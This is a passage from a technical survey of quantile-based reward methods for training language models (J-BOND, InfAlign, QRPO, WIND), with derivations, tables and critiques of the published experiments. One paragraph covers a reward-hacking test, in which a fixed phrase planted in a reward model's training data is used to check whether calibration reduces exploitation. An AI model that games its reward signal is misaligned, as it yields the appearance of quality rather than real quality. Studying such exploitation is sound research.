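$$r_{\text{J}}(y) = -\log 16 \cdot \mathbb{1}\{r(y'_1) > r(y) \text{ and } r(y'_2) > r(y)\}.$$

A response that loses to both samples gets about −2.77, and any other response gets 0. One anchor sample beats $y$ with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is now the quantile of $y$ under the anchor. The two samples are independent, so both beat it with probability $(1-p)^2$, and

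$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{J}}(y)] = -\log 16 \cdot (1-p)^2.$$

Sessa and colleagues chose the constant to make this expectation correct for a median response. For a penalty $\alpha$, this requires $\alpha(1-0.5)^2 = \log 0.5$, which gives $\alpha = -4\log 2 = -\log 16$. They penalise a response only when it loses to both reference samples, to imitate the concave shape of the logarithm.

| Quantile $p$ | Log quantile | Expected J-BOND reward | Standard deviation of the reward |
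|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

Between quantiles of about 0.11 and 0.5, the expected J-BOND reward is slightly lower than the log quantile, by 0.17 at most. Outside that range it is higher. The penalty for very bad responses can't exceed 2.77, so a response at quantile 0.001 gets nearly the same expected reward as one at 0.01, although their log quantiles differ by 2.3. Moving from quantile 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.095 to the log quantile but only 0.027 to the expected reward.

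This bias has little effect on a single round of best-of-2. With $\beta = 1$, the value that corresponds to $N = 2$, the optimal policy for the J-BOND reward weights each response by $16^{-(1-p)^2}$ instead of $p$. Both weights are 1 for the best response and 0.5 for the median one. The resulting policy would beat the anchor 68% of the time, compared with 67% for exact best-of-2. The main difference is that the worst 1% of the anchor's responses would keep 0.12% of the probability instead of 0.01%.

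### How much noise remains

The noise is a bigger problem than the bias. For a median response, the reward has a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a single reward is weak evidence of that response's quality. When the policy equals the anchor, the variance from the random choice of anchor samples is 1.5 times the variance from real differences between responses. For a plain count of 16 samples, the ratio is one eighth.

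Two samples can still be the better use of a fixed budget. By those ratios, J-BOND needs about 2.2 times as many prompts to average the noise down to the same level, but each prompt takes 3 generations instead of 17, so it needs about 40% as many generations in total. This rough calculation ignores the extra gradient computations, assumes prompts are plentiful, and treats the two rewards as equally useful even though their shapes differ.

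### What a fixed number of comparisons can estimate

J-BOND's reward has a quadratic expectation, and with two samples no reward based on comparisons could have done better than a quadratic. Suppose a developer compares $y$ with $k$ independent samples and $m$ of them have rewards no higher than that of $y$. An estimator assigns some value $t_m$ to each possible count, and its expectation is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} t_m \binom{k}{m} p^m (1-p)^{k-m}.$$

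Every term is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $k$, so the sum is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. Conversely, any polynomial of degree at most $k$ comes from some choice of the values $t_m$, because the $k+1$ polynomials that multiply these values are linearly independent and therefore span the space, which has dimension $k+1$. Using the order of wins and losses as well as their number doesn't help, because averaging over the possible orders gives an estimator with the same expectation that uses only the count.

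A function of $p$ therefore has an unbiased estimator exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, includes this proof and credits the result to Halmos (1946). The logarithm is not a polynomial, so it has no unbiased estimator, however large $k$ is.

J-BOND sets $t_0 = -\log 16$ and $t_1 = t_2 = 0$, but two samples also allow other quadratics. The logarithm has the series $\log p = -(1-p) - (1-p)^2/2 - \dots$, and two samples can estimate the first two terms without bias. The reward would then be 0 for a response that beats both samples, −0.5 for one that beats a single sample and −1.5 for one that loses to both. Its expectation is −0.105 at quantile 0.9, almost exactly the log quantile, and −0.28 at quantile 0.75. Its standard deviation at the median is 0.54, less than half of J-BOND's.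 However, it penalizes bad responses much too little, with an expectation of −1.3 at quantile 0.1, where the log quantile is −2.3.

J-BOND barely separates good responses because it gives the same reward for beating one sample as for beating two, not because it uses few samples. Sessa and colleagues report seeing no gains from also rewarding the intermediate case, but they don't give the values they tried or the results.

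### The moving anchor

A reward that only penalises double losses stops working once the policy rarely loses. Against a fixed reference policy, a perfect best-of-N policy loses to both samples with probability

$$\int_0^1 N p^{N-1} (1-p)^2 \, dp = \frac{2}{(N+1)(N+2)}.$$

A response from a best-of-$N$ policy is penalized with probability 1/3 for $N = 1$, 1/6 for $N = 2$, 1/45 for $N = 8$, and about 1/2,100 for $N = 64$. In a batch of 128 responses from a best-of-64 policy, usually none would be penalized, so all would have the same reward.

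J-BOND avoids this by using the moving anchor of iterative BOND. Each round trains towards the best-of-2 of the current anchor, which doubles $N$. Suppose the anchor has reached best-of-$N$, and let $p$ be the quantile of a response under the original reference. An anchor sample is then equivalent to the best of $N$ reference samples. The response beats it only if it beats all $N$, so its quantile under the anchor is $p^N$.

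This brings good responses back into the range where we can tell them apart using two samples. Under the original reference, responses at quantiles 0.99 and 0.999 both have an expected J-BOND reward of almost exactly 0. Under a best-of-64 anchor, their quantiles are 0.53 and 0.94, and their expected rewards are −0.62 and −0.01. When the policy is between the anchor and the anchor's best-of-2 version, a sixth to a third of its responses receive the penalty.

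In practice J-BOND has no separate rounds. After every training step it moves the anchor's weights $\theta_{\text{anchor}}$ a little towards the policy's weights $\theta$, in what is called an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \eta\,\theta.$$

With $\eta = 0.02$, the anchor trails the policy by about 50 steps. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their output distributions, so the doubling of $N$ is only approximate here.

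### One training step

For each prompt in the batch, J-BOND does the following:

1. It generates one response from the policy and two from the anchor, and the reward model scores all three.
2. It computes a fine-tuning gradient that makes the better anchor sample more likely. This is the forward half of the Jeffreys divergence.
3. It computes the J-BOND reward of the policy's response and subtracts $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)$, the penalty for moving away from the anchor. It can also subtract the average result of the other responses in the batch as a baseline. The outcome scales the policy gradient for the backward half.
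4. It adds a further KL penalty towards the anchor, with weight $\gamma$.

The anchor samples therefore serve as both training examples and the comparison group. J-BOND draws only one policy response per prompt, so the baseline has to come from other prompts. Raw rewards from easy and difficult prompts would not be comparable, but quantile-based rewards are, because a response as good as the anchor's average output has a similar chance of a penalty on every prompt.

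Two misprints could mislead anyone who implements the method. The published pseudocode gives the extra KL penalty the opposite sign to the one its formula requires, so a literal implementation would push the policy away from the anchor. The appendix also states the reward at one point with "no higher than" instead of "lower than", which would penalise a response that ties with both samples. On a pass/fail task, this would penalise a correct answer whenever both samples are also correct.

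### The Gemma experiments of 2024

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Gemma 2B and 7B, small open models that Google released in 2024 and has since replaced. They trained the models as conversational assistants, using a large reward model, batches of 128 and a Jeffreys weight of 0.5. The baseline was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which maximised the raw reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the fixed reference policy. They ran it with two policy responses per prompt and tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1.

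On the 7B model, REINFORCE's results depended heavily on the penalty weight. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence from the reference policy grew steadily, and its reward was higher at equal divergence than that of any REINFORCE run. J-BOND penalises only the distance from the moving anchor, so it does not stop the policy from drifting away from the reference policy. A developer controls that drift by choosing when to stop training.

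The trained 7B models also differed on standard benchmarks. Each score is from the best checkpoint that Sessa and colleagues evaluated.

| Benchmark | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The difference on GSM8K is too large to be chance over its 1,319 test questions. The gap on GPQA is less certain because that test has only a few hundred questions. Google's Gemini model also compared the answers with those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and J-BOND's average was higher by only 0.01 to 0.03.

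These results support J-BOND as a whole. The two algorithms differ in the reward, the fine-tuning on anchor samples, the moving anchor and the weight averaging, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two-sample estimate helped or hurt. Further runs varied some of the other parts. An averaged anchor gave the same reward as one replaced every 50 steps, at a clearly lower KL divergence. A faster-moving anchor raised the reward sooner, and a larger $\gamma$ slowed the drift and improved the trade-off. Of the five Jeffreys weights tested, 0.5 worked best.

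No run varied the number of anchor samples alone. Such a test would be easy to set up, because more samples can estimate the same quadratic with less noise. If $L$ of $k$ anchor samples beat the response, the standard unbiased estimator of $(1-p)^2$, which *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives for powers of any degree up to $k$, is

$$\frac{L(L-1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

For $k = 2$ this is 1 when the policy's sample loses to both reference samples and 0 otherwise, so multiplying it by $-\log 16$ gives the J-BOND reward. With 16 reference samples, the standard deviation at the median would fall from 1.20 to 0.35 and the expectation would stay the same. Training with 2, 4 and 16 reference samples would show how much the noise harms training.

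One comparison holds the estimator constant. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with the same two-sample reward, a fixed anchor and only the backward divergence, as a less compute-intensive version of Amini and colleagues' method. They used values of $N$ from 4 to 512, and J-BOND had the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. But the two-sample reward works worst with a fixed anchor. For $N = 512$, the optimal policy under this reward is only about as far from the reference as best-of-69, and it would receive a penalty for about one response in 2,800. The result is therefore good evidence for moving the anchor when samples are few, but weak evidence against the original method, which used 200 samples per prompt.

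### Later uses and tests

According to the preprint, Sessa and colleagues also used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, which Google released. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning based on "improved versions of BOND" and two weight-averaging methods, but doesn't give the number of anchor samples or the form of the quantile reward. The rewards it lists include pass/fail signals, such as whether code runs correctly. The original J-BOND reward would suit these poorly on difficult prompts. If the anchor solves a problem one time in ten, a failed attempt has an expected reward of −0.03 and a successful one gets 0, so the policy gradient would hardly favour the rare success.

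An independent test was less favourable. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with a variant of J-BOND and with their own method, WIND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 after the first iteration to 7.78 after the third, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20. WIND also scored higher on the other three benchmarks, though by less than 0.1 points on one. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so the small decline may be noise. The test also didn't use J-BOND itself, and its preference model compared pairs of responses, whereas BOND's reward model scores each response separately.

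Unlike J-BOND, WIND drops the logarithm. The plain quantile is a polynomial of degree one, so a single comparison estimates it without bias. WIND generates two responses per prompt from the current policy and uses the result of comparing them as a noisy target in a squared-error regression. The best prediction under squared error is the average of the target, so the regression averages over the noise, and Yang and colleagues argue that extra comparisons per prompt are unnecessary. QRPO can train on a single reference sample for a similar reason.

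Yang and colleagues also examined how much omitting the logarithm matters when the anchor keeps moving. They proved that iterated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium, a policy that is optimal when the reward is the log quantile under that same policy. Without a KL penalty towards the original reference, this policy is also an equilibrium for the plain quantile. With a small penalty, the two equilibria differ, but the gap shrinks exponentially as the penalty weight approaches zero. A simulation with 20 prompts and 100 possible responses per prompt was consistent with these results.

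## Computing reference rewards once before training in InfAlign and QRPO

J-BOND draws new anchor samples at every step because its anchor keeps changing. If the reference policy is fixed, a developer can instead store the rewards of $k$ reference samples per prompt before training and use them to look up the quantile of each new response. Amini and colleagues did this with 200 samples, InfAlign uses 100, and QRPO uses between 1 and 20.

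How many generations this saves depends on how many times training uses each prompt. If the policy generates one response per prompt in each of 80 passes through the data, storing 100 reference rewards per prompt adds 1.25 generations per response. J-BOND adds two, and compares each response with only those 2 samples instead of 100. Drawing 16 fresh samples for each response would take 1,280 generations per prompt over the same 80 passes. With a single pass, storing rewards doesn't reduce the number of generations, but a developer can still produce them in one large batch on many machines before training starts.

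### Calibration in InfAlign

InfAlign estimates the quantile of each response, transforms the estimate to suit how users will later use the model's outputs, and trains on the result with PPO. Balashankar and colleagues compare each response with the 100 stored rewards, counting ties at half weight. With 100 samples, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound on the error is 0.14 at 95% confidence. They did not try other sample sizes, so their experiments don't show whether 100 was more than necessary.

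InfAlign estimates that calibration takes about 29% of total training time. This figure appears to come from counting 100 forward passes per prompt for calibration and 80 training updates, each equivalent to three forward passes because the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. That gives $100/(100+240)$, or 29%. The calculation leaves out the 80 responses per prompt that PPO generates. It also assumes that generating a response is no slower than one pass over the finished text, although generation is usually slower because it produces tokens one at a time.

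The policy and the reward model were versions of PaLM-2 S, and a larger PaLM-2 model judged the responses. On two Anthropic dialogue tasks, the plain quantile gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than BOND, IPO (which optimises win rates directly from preference data) and the method of Gui and colleagues. On Reddit summaries, it was about as good as the best of these methods. With exponential transformations, InfAlign's win rate under best-of-4 sampling was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. When an attacker kept the worst of four responses, the gain on harmlessness was up to 5%.

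It isn't clear that every run used the full count. Balashankar and colleagues refer to calibration "based on the median rewards per-prompt" when describing the harmlessness result, but they don't define this procedure elsewhere.

They also compared InfAlign with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a fresh group of responses from the current policy for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. With groups of 100 and two passes through the data, GRPO scored 200 responses per prompt, close to InfAlign's 180 (100 stored and 80 in training). The two had similar ordinary win rates, and InfAlign did better under best-of-4, which GRPO does not train for. The result doesn't isolate the effect of storing rewards, because GRPO's comparison group also changes with the policy, while InfAlign's stays fixed.

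Exact calibration never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it can't produce the reduction in reward hacking that Balashankar and colleagues report. They added a fixed phrase to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data, then tested the model on pairs with the phrase in the worse response. The calibrated model chose the right response more often than the uncalibrated model did. The improvement must come from some other difference between the models, perhaps from training a new reward model on calibrated scores, but they do not describe how they built the calibrated model for this test.

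### Steep transformations magnify errors

The transformation $e^{10p}$ for best-of-4 is close to a theoretical optimum. Because reference quantiles are uniform whatever the prompt or reward model, Balashankar and colleagues could search for good transformations on a toy problem, in which a response is just a number between 0 and 1. For best-of-N, the optimal transformation $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{N-1}\, v^{N-1}\, dv,$$

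where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the trained policy's quantiles. $F$ itself depends on $\Phi$, since its density is proportional to $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$, so they alternated between the two equations until the solution settled. They found $e^{5p}$ almost as good as this solution for best-of-2, and $e^{10p}$ almost as good for best-of-4.

The slope of $\Phi$ is $N^2 F(u)^{N-1}u^{N-1}$. For $N = 4$ it is 16 at the top of the scale and at most 0.25 at the median, so a small error in the quantile of an excellent response changes the reward at least 64 times as much as the same error for a median one. The exponential has a similar shape. The table shows the effect with 100 reference samples for the reward $e^{10p}/e^{10}$, which runs from almost 0 to 1. The last column multiplies the standard deviation of the count by the slope.

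| Quantile | Transformed reward | Standard deviation of the estimated quantile | Standard deviation of the transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.043 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.09 |

The count is most accurate near the ends of the scale, but this transformation is so steep near the top that the error after the transformation is largest there. It peaks at 13% of the full range, at a quantile of about 0.95. With 16 samples, the peak would be about 33%. For the safety transformation $-e^{-10p}$, which is steepest at the bottom, the error peaks near 0.05.

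Curvature also causes bias. If ties are absent, the expectation has an exact form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\hat p}\right] = \left(1 - p + p\,e^{t/k}\right)^k.$$

For $t = 10$ and a response at quantile 0.9, the reward is on average 4.5% too high with 100 samples and 27% too high with 16. This bias is a good reason for InfAlign to use many more samples than BOND. Unlike the logarithm, the exponential stays finite when a response beats none of the reference samples, so zero counts need no special rule.

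Anyone reproducing the runs also has to work out the scale of the reward. The published formula gives rewards of up to about 22,000, while Balashankar and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.09. With those values, the KL penalty would have almost no effect, so they presumably rescaled the reward, but they don't mention doing so.

### The loss in QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues, who presented QRPO at NeurIPS 2025, replace reinforcement learning with a regression. With the quantile as the reward, the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

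$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = p(y) - \beta \log Z.$$

The right-hand side is a target for how much more or less likely than before each response should become. QRPO trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to match it under squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat p(y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right].$$

The equation holds for every response, so the training responses can come from the reference policy, another model or a human. Earlier regression methods could not use it directly because its normaliser $Z$ (the partition function) was unknown. DPO and a related method, REBEL, cancel $Z$ by subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt, so they can learn only from differences between responses.

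For the quantile, subtraction is unnecessary. $Z$ is the average of $e^{p(y)/\beta}$ over reference samples, whose quantiles are uniform, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

$Z$ is the same for all prompts and can be computed without sampling. In code, Matrenok and colleagues drop the $-1$, which makes $\beta \log Z$ equal to $1 + \beta\log\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this changes the target by less than 0.00001.

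The offline algorithm runs as follows:

1. For every training response, compute its reward and its log probability under the reference policy.
2. For every prompt, draw $k$ reference samples and store their rewards.
3. Start the policy as a copy of the reference policy. Minimise the loss by gradient descent, with the stored rewards supplying $\hat p(y)$.

The third step involves no generation. Matrenok and colleagues draw the reference samples at temperature 1 without truncating unlikely tokens, so the samples follow the reference policy exactly. In early experiments, a lower temperature made the stored rewards less varied and the trained model worse.

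### Estimating the quantile or the normaliser

A developer could keep the raw reward and estimate $Z$ for each prompt from the same reference samples. Matrenok and colleagues compare the two options for rewards that follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variable $e^{r/\beta}$ then has a variance of $e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1$ times its squared mean. Averaging $k$ samples divides this by $k$, and a linear approximation of the logarithm gives

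$$\mathrm{std}\left(\beta \log \hat Z\right) \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1}.$$

The corresponding error for the quantile is that of a count, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, which never exceeds 0.16 for ten samples.

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the relative variance is $e^{100}$. Matrenok and colleagues conclude that an adequate estimate would take $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, which they give as about $10^{40}$, but $e^{100}$ is $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. The larger number fits their formula, because $e^{100}$ samples bring the error down to 0.1 standard deviations of the reward, whereas $10^{40}$ would leave an error of about 5. The smaller figure therefore looks like loose rounding. Drawing either number of samples is infeasible. So many are needed because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ depends mostly on rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which a reference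 sample reaches about once in $10^{23}$ draws.

The formula only applies to sample sizes well above $e^{100}$, so it is of little use for realistic ones. At ten samples it would give an error of $10^{20}$, which is impossible for the logarithm of an average of such values. With so few samples, the largest reward dominates the estimate, and the main problem is bias rather than noise. In this example, $\beta \log \hat Z$ would average about 1.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the true value is 5.

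The comparison also uses the same $\beta$ for rewards on different scales. The optimal policy for the Gaussian reward has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2) = 50$ from the reference policy. For the quantile reward at $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is 1.3. The Gaussian reward gives the same divergence when $\beta$ is about $0.62\sigma$. The relative variance is then 12.5, and about 1,250 samples are enough to estimate $Z$ to within 10%.

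At equal divergence and equal sample size, estimating $Z$ still produces about 1.5 times as much noise as estimating quantiles, relative to the spread of the rewards. This ratio grows as the penalty weakens. By the same calculation, it is about 76 for a quantile reward with $\beta = 0.001$, a value that Matrenok and colleagues used in their main chat runs. The case for estimating the quantile is therefore strong at small $\beta$ and modest at $\beta = 0.1$.

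### Which responses become more likely

When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so the log ratio in the loss is zero. The first update raises the probability of a response if $\hat p(y)$ exceeds $\beta \log Z$ and lowers it otherwise. The threshold is about 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.95 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 0.001$. If the training responses come from the reference policy, training should therefore make at least three quarters of them less likely.

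When Matrenok and colleagues trained on responses from the reference policy, the average probability of those responses fell for every $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. They also trained on an existing preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$ the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at $\beta = 0.01$ and below, both became less likely.

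An estimate from a few samples often falls on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a response at quantile 0.7 has a true target of $0.7 - 0.77 = -0.07$, so training should make it slightly less likely. With three reference samples, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It exceeds 0.77 only if the response beats all three, which happens with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%.

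| Reference samples | Probability of a wrong increase | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.05 |

The probability doesn't fall steadily between these sizes. It rises from 24% with four samples to 53% with five, because a response that beats three of four samples gets an estimate just under the threshold, while one that beats four of five gets an estimate just over it. With twenty samples, the estimate still gives the wrong direction almost a quarter of the time, since the response lies only 0.07 from the threshold and the estimate's standard deviation is 0.10.

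### Why one reference sample can be enough

The high error rates in the table matter less than they seem to, because the size of each update matters as well as its direction. With one reference sample, the response at quantile 0.7 gets a target of $+0.23$ in 70% of draws and $-0.77$ in the other 30%. These average to $-0.07$, which is the true target.

This holds for every response. The gradient step is proportional to

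$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat p(y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

in which $\hat p(y)$ appears only to the first power. The counting estimate is unbiased for any $k$, so if the reference samples are independent of the response, the expected gradient is the one that the true quantile would give. The noise does raise the expected loss for each response by $p(1-p)/k$, but this amount does not depend on the policy, so the best policy stays the same.

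Magpie-Air, one of the datasets Matrenok and colleagues used, has 98,000 prompts with two responses each, which provide nearly 200,000 such targets. Even if each target is only 0 or 1, a network that has learned what good responses have in common can average over them. A small $k$ makes learning slower and less stable. Unbiased gradients also don't guarantee unbiased steps. The runs used the optimiser Adam, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so noisier gradients lead to smaller steps in the useful direction.

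The argument fails for most transformations of the quantile, because $k$ comparisons can estimate only polynomials of degree up to $k$ without bias. With a single reference sample, any transformation $f$ takes only the values $f(0)$ and $f(1)$, so its average is linear in $p$. A developer who wanted InfAlign's nonlinear reward would instead get the plain quantile on a different scale, with a normaliser that is no longer correct for it.

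With one reference sample and a very small $\beta$, QRPO does little more than penalise responses that lose. The best models on Magpie-Air used $\beta = 0.0003$, which gives a threshold of 0.998. A response that beats its reference sample starts with a target of $+0.002$, and one that loses starts with a target of $-0.998$, so the initial push from a loss is about 400 times as strong as that from a win. J-BOND has a similar asymmetry, but a response has to lose twice. Matrenok and colleagues note that in this regime good responses gain probability only because the network generalises from the bad ones. They saw rapid improvement followed by sharp degradation, and advise against such small values when a model has to keep many different skills.

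### How many samples improved the trained model

Matrenok and colleagues tested the effect of the number of reference samples by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air prompts at several values of $\beta$. They computed rewards with ArmoRM, a reward model trained to reduce the usual bias towards long answers. One set of runs used training responses from the reference policy, and the other used the dataset's original responses, written by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

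When the model was trained on the reference policy's responses, its average reward rose steadily as the number of reference samples grew. The reward hardly changed with training on the stronger model's responses, where one or three samples were enough for nearly the best result. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy's responses gave the better model once there were a moderate number of reference samples. At $\beta = 0.003$, the stronger model's responses did best overall, and the reference policy's responses needed many reference samples to come close. Matrenok and colleagues plot these results without stating the values.

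They attribute the contrast to where the responses fall in the reference distribution. The reference policy's own responses lie where reference rewards are dense, so additional samples help tell them apart, but a stronger model's responses lie in the thin upper tail, where more samples add little information. The counting error is also smaller there. With one sample, its standard deviation is 0.22 at quantile 0.95, compared with 0.5 at the median.

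This may explain only part of the result. For each prompt, Magpie-Air pairs the best and worst of five responses, and the worst need not be near the top of the reference distribution. In the preference dataset that Matrenok and colleagues don't name, the preferred responses averaged 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, near the middle of the scale. If Magpie-Air is similar, a simpler explanation is that the two responses differ so much that a crude estimate can separate them. At those averages, one reference sample would put the estimated quantile at 1 for 91% of the preferred responses and 45% of the rejected ones.

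The error bars also leave out the variation between draws of the reference samples. They are labelled as standard deviations over three seeds, but Matrenok and colleagues explain elsewhere that they lacked the resources to repeat training and repeated only the generation and scoring of test responses. Each point therefore comes from a single draw. With one sample per prompt, the variation between draws could be considerable, although averaging over 98,000 prompts should reduce it. They also chose the best learning rate and checkpoint separately for each number of samples. Part of the difference between neighbouring points may therefore be chance, and the steady trend across many points is better evidence than any single comparison.

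### Results with one, three and twenty samples

In their main chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many models of varying quality. The baselines were DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a version of DPO that corrects for response length. Each method had the same number of hyperparameter settings. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, against an older GPT-4 model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.

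| Model and training data | Reference samples | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 1 | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 1 | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 3 | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 3 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

QRPO had the highest score or tied for it in every row, but without the length adjustment it was about three points behind DPO and SimPO for Mistral on Magpie-Air. Matrenok and colleagues say on their project page that QRPO does not need many reference rewards, and these results support that claim for the best configurations. All the best QRPO models on Magpie-Air trained on the stronger model's responses, where extra samples had made little difference.

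The detailed results are less encouraging when the training responses come from the reference policy. In one setting, Matrenok and colleagues paired two of the policy's own responses at random. For Mistral on UltraFeedback, with three reference samples, the best QRPO checkpoint was step 0, the untrained model. None of the learning rates and values of $\beta$ they tried improved results on the validation prompts, while DPO improved clearly on the same kind of data. Supervised fine-tuning before QRPO did not help either. Results with Llama were better, and with one reference sample on Magpie-Air, QRPO matched DPO's reward in the corresponding setting. The failure on Mistral is what we would expect if three samples were too few for responses from the middle of the scale, but it may have another cause, since these runs don't vary the number of reference samples.

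The coding experiment used 20 reference samples for each of about 2,600 LeetCode problems, and the reward was the share of test cases passed. On the test set, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of test cases on average, against 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the initial model. But the test set had only about 114 problems, and on a validation set of the same size, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%, so QRPO's lead over DPO could easily be chance.

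### Responses counted among their own reference samples

Reference samples are already paid for, and Matrenok and colleagues point out that a developer can also train on them. But if a response is among its own $k$ reference samples, one of its comparisons is with itself, and it always counts as a success. The other $k-1$ comparisons succeed with probability $p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \frac{1 + (k-1)p}{k} = p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

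The estimate is too high by $(1-p)/k$ on average. For a response at quantile 0.7 with 20 samples, the bias is only 0.015, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of a wrong increase rises from 24% to 28%. With three samples, the bias is 0.1 and the average estimate is 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.77, so even the average update goes in the wrong direction. With one sample, every response gets a quantile of 1 and the reward model has no influence.

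The PyTorch loss function that Matrenok and colleagues publish compares the response's reward with every stored reward and takes the average, without excluding the response itself. Other code could exclude it beforehand, but their description of the LeetCode data suggests that it doesn't, because the ten training pairs for each problem come from the same 20 completions that QRPO uses to calculate the quantiles. For LeetCode, the bias is at most 0.05 and doesn't change the order of the solutions. For the chat experiments, they don't state whether the one or three reference samples were separate from the responses used in training.

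A developer can avoid the bias by subtracting the self-comparison and using $(k\hat p - 1)/(k-1)$, which requires at least two samples.

Ties may matter more than self-comparison in the coding task. Matrenok and colleagues treat the pass rate as continuous because a typical problem has 100 test cases. But on a difficult problem, all 20 solutions might fail every test. Each would then get a quantile of 1, because ties count fully. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best value in this experiment, every failed solution would have a target of $+0.05$, so training would make it more likely. Counting ties at half weight, as InfAlign does, would give a quantile of 0.5 and make the failed solutions less likely. Dropping such problems would also avoid the mistake, but Matrenok and colleagues don't mention doing so.

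### Errors that persist through training

Stored samples give the same error every time training returns to a response. Suppose the response at quantile 0.7 beat all three of its stored reference samples, so that its target is $+0.23$ at every visit. A policy trained for enough passes to fit this target exactly would make the response $e^{0.23/0.1}$, or about ten times, as likely as before, whereas the true target would make it half as likely. With fresh samples at each visit, the target would vary and the policy would settle near the correct average.

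QRPO's main runs made only one pass through the data, so training rarely repeated the error in a response's estimated quantile. InfAlign made 80 passes. PPO generates a new response on each pass, but the stored rewards stay the same, so the quantile estimates are off in the same parts of a prompt's reward range every time. With 100 samples, this error has a standard deviation of 0.05 for a response with the median reward.

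For the same total number of generations, however, fresh samples would do no better. Drawing two new samples at each of 50 visits also uses 100 samples, and the average of the 50 estimates for a given response equals one count over all 100, so it has the same error. Storing the samples makes all 100 available from the first step, which reduces the noise in each update and the bias from any nonlinear transformation of the estimate. Fresh samples are better only if the developer generates more of them or if the reference policy changes during training.

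The reference policy may have to change when training succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the trained policy is much better than the reference, and suggest training in rounds with an updated reference. Each update requires new reference samples, as in iterative BOND. The old responses are still useful as training data, because QRPO can learn from responses from any source, but they need new quantiles.

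## Training a classifier to predict the quantile in BOND

Counting estimates a prompt's quantiles using only that prompt's own reference samples. In an appendix to BOND, Sessa and colleagues object that this wastes information. Suppose a developer has good estimates for one news article and moves on to a second article on a similar subject. The reference policy's summaries of both articles may have similar reward distributions, but counting estimates the second article's quantiles from new samples alone.

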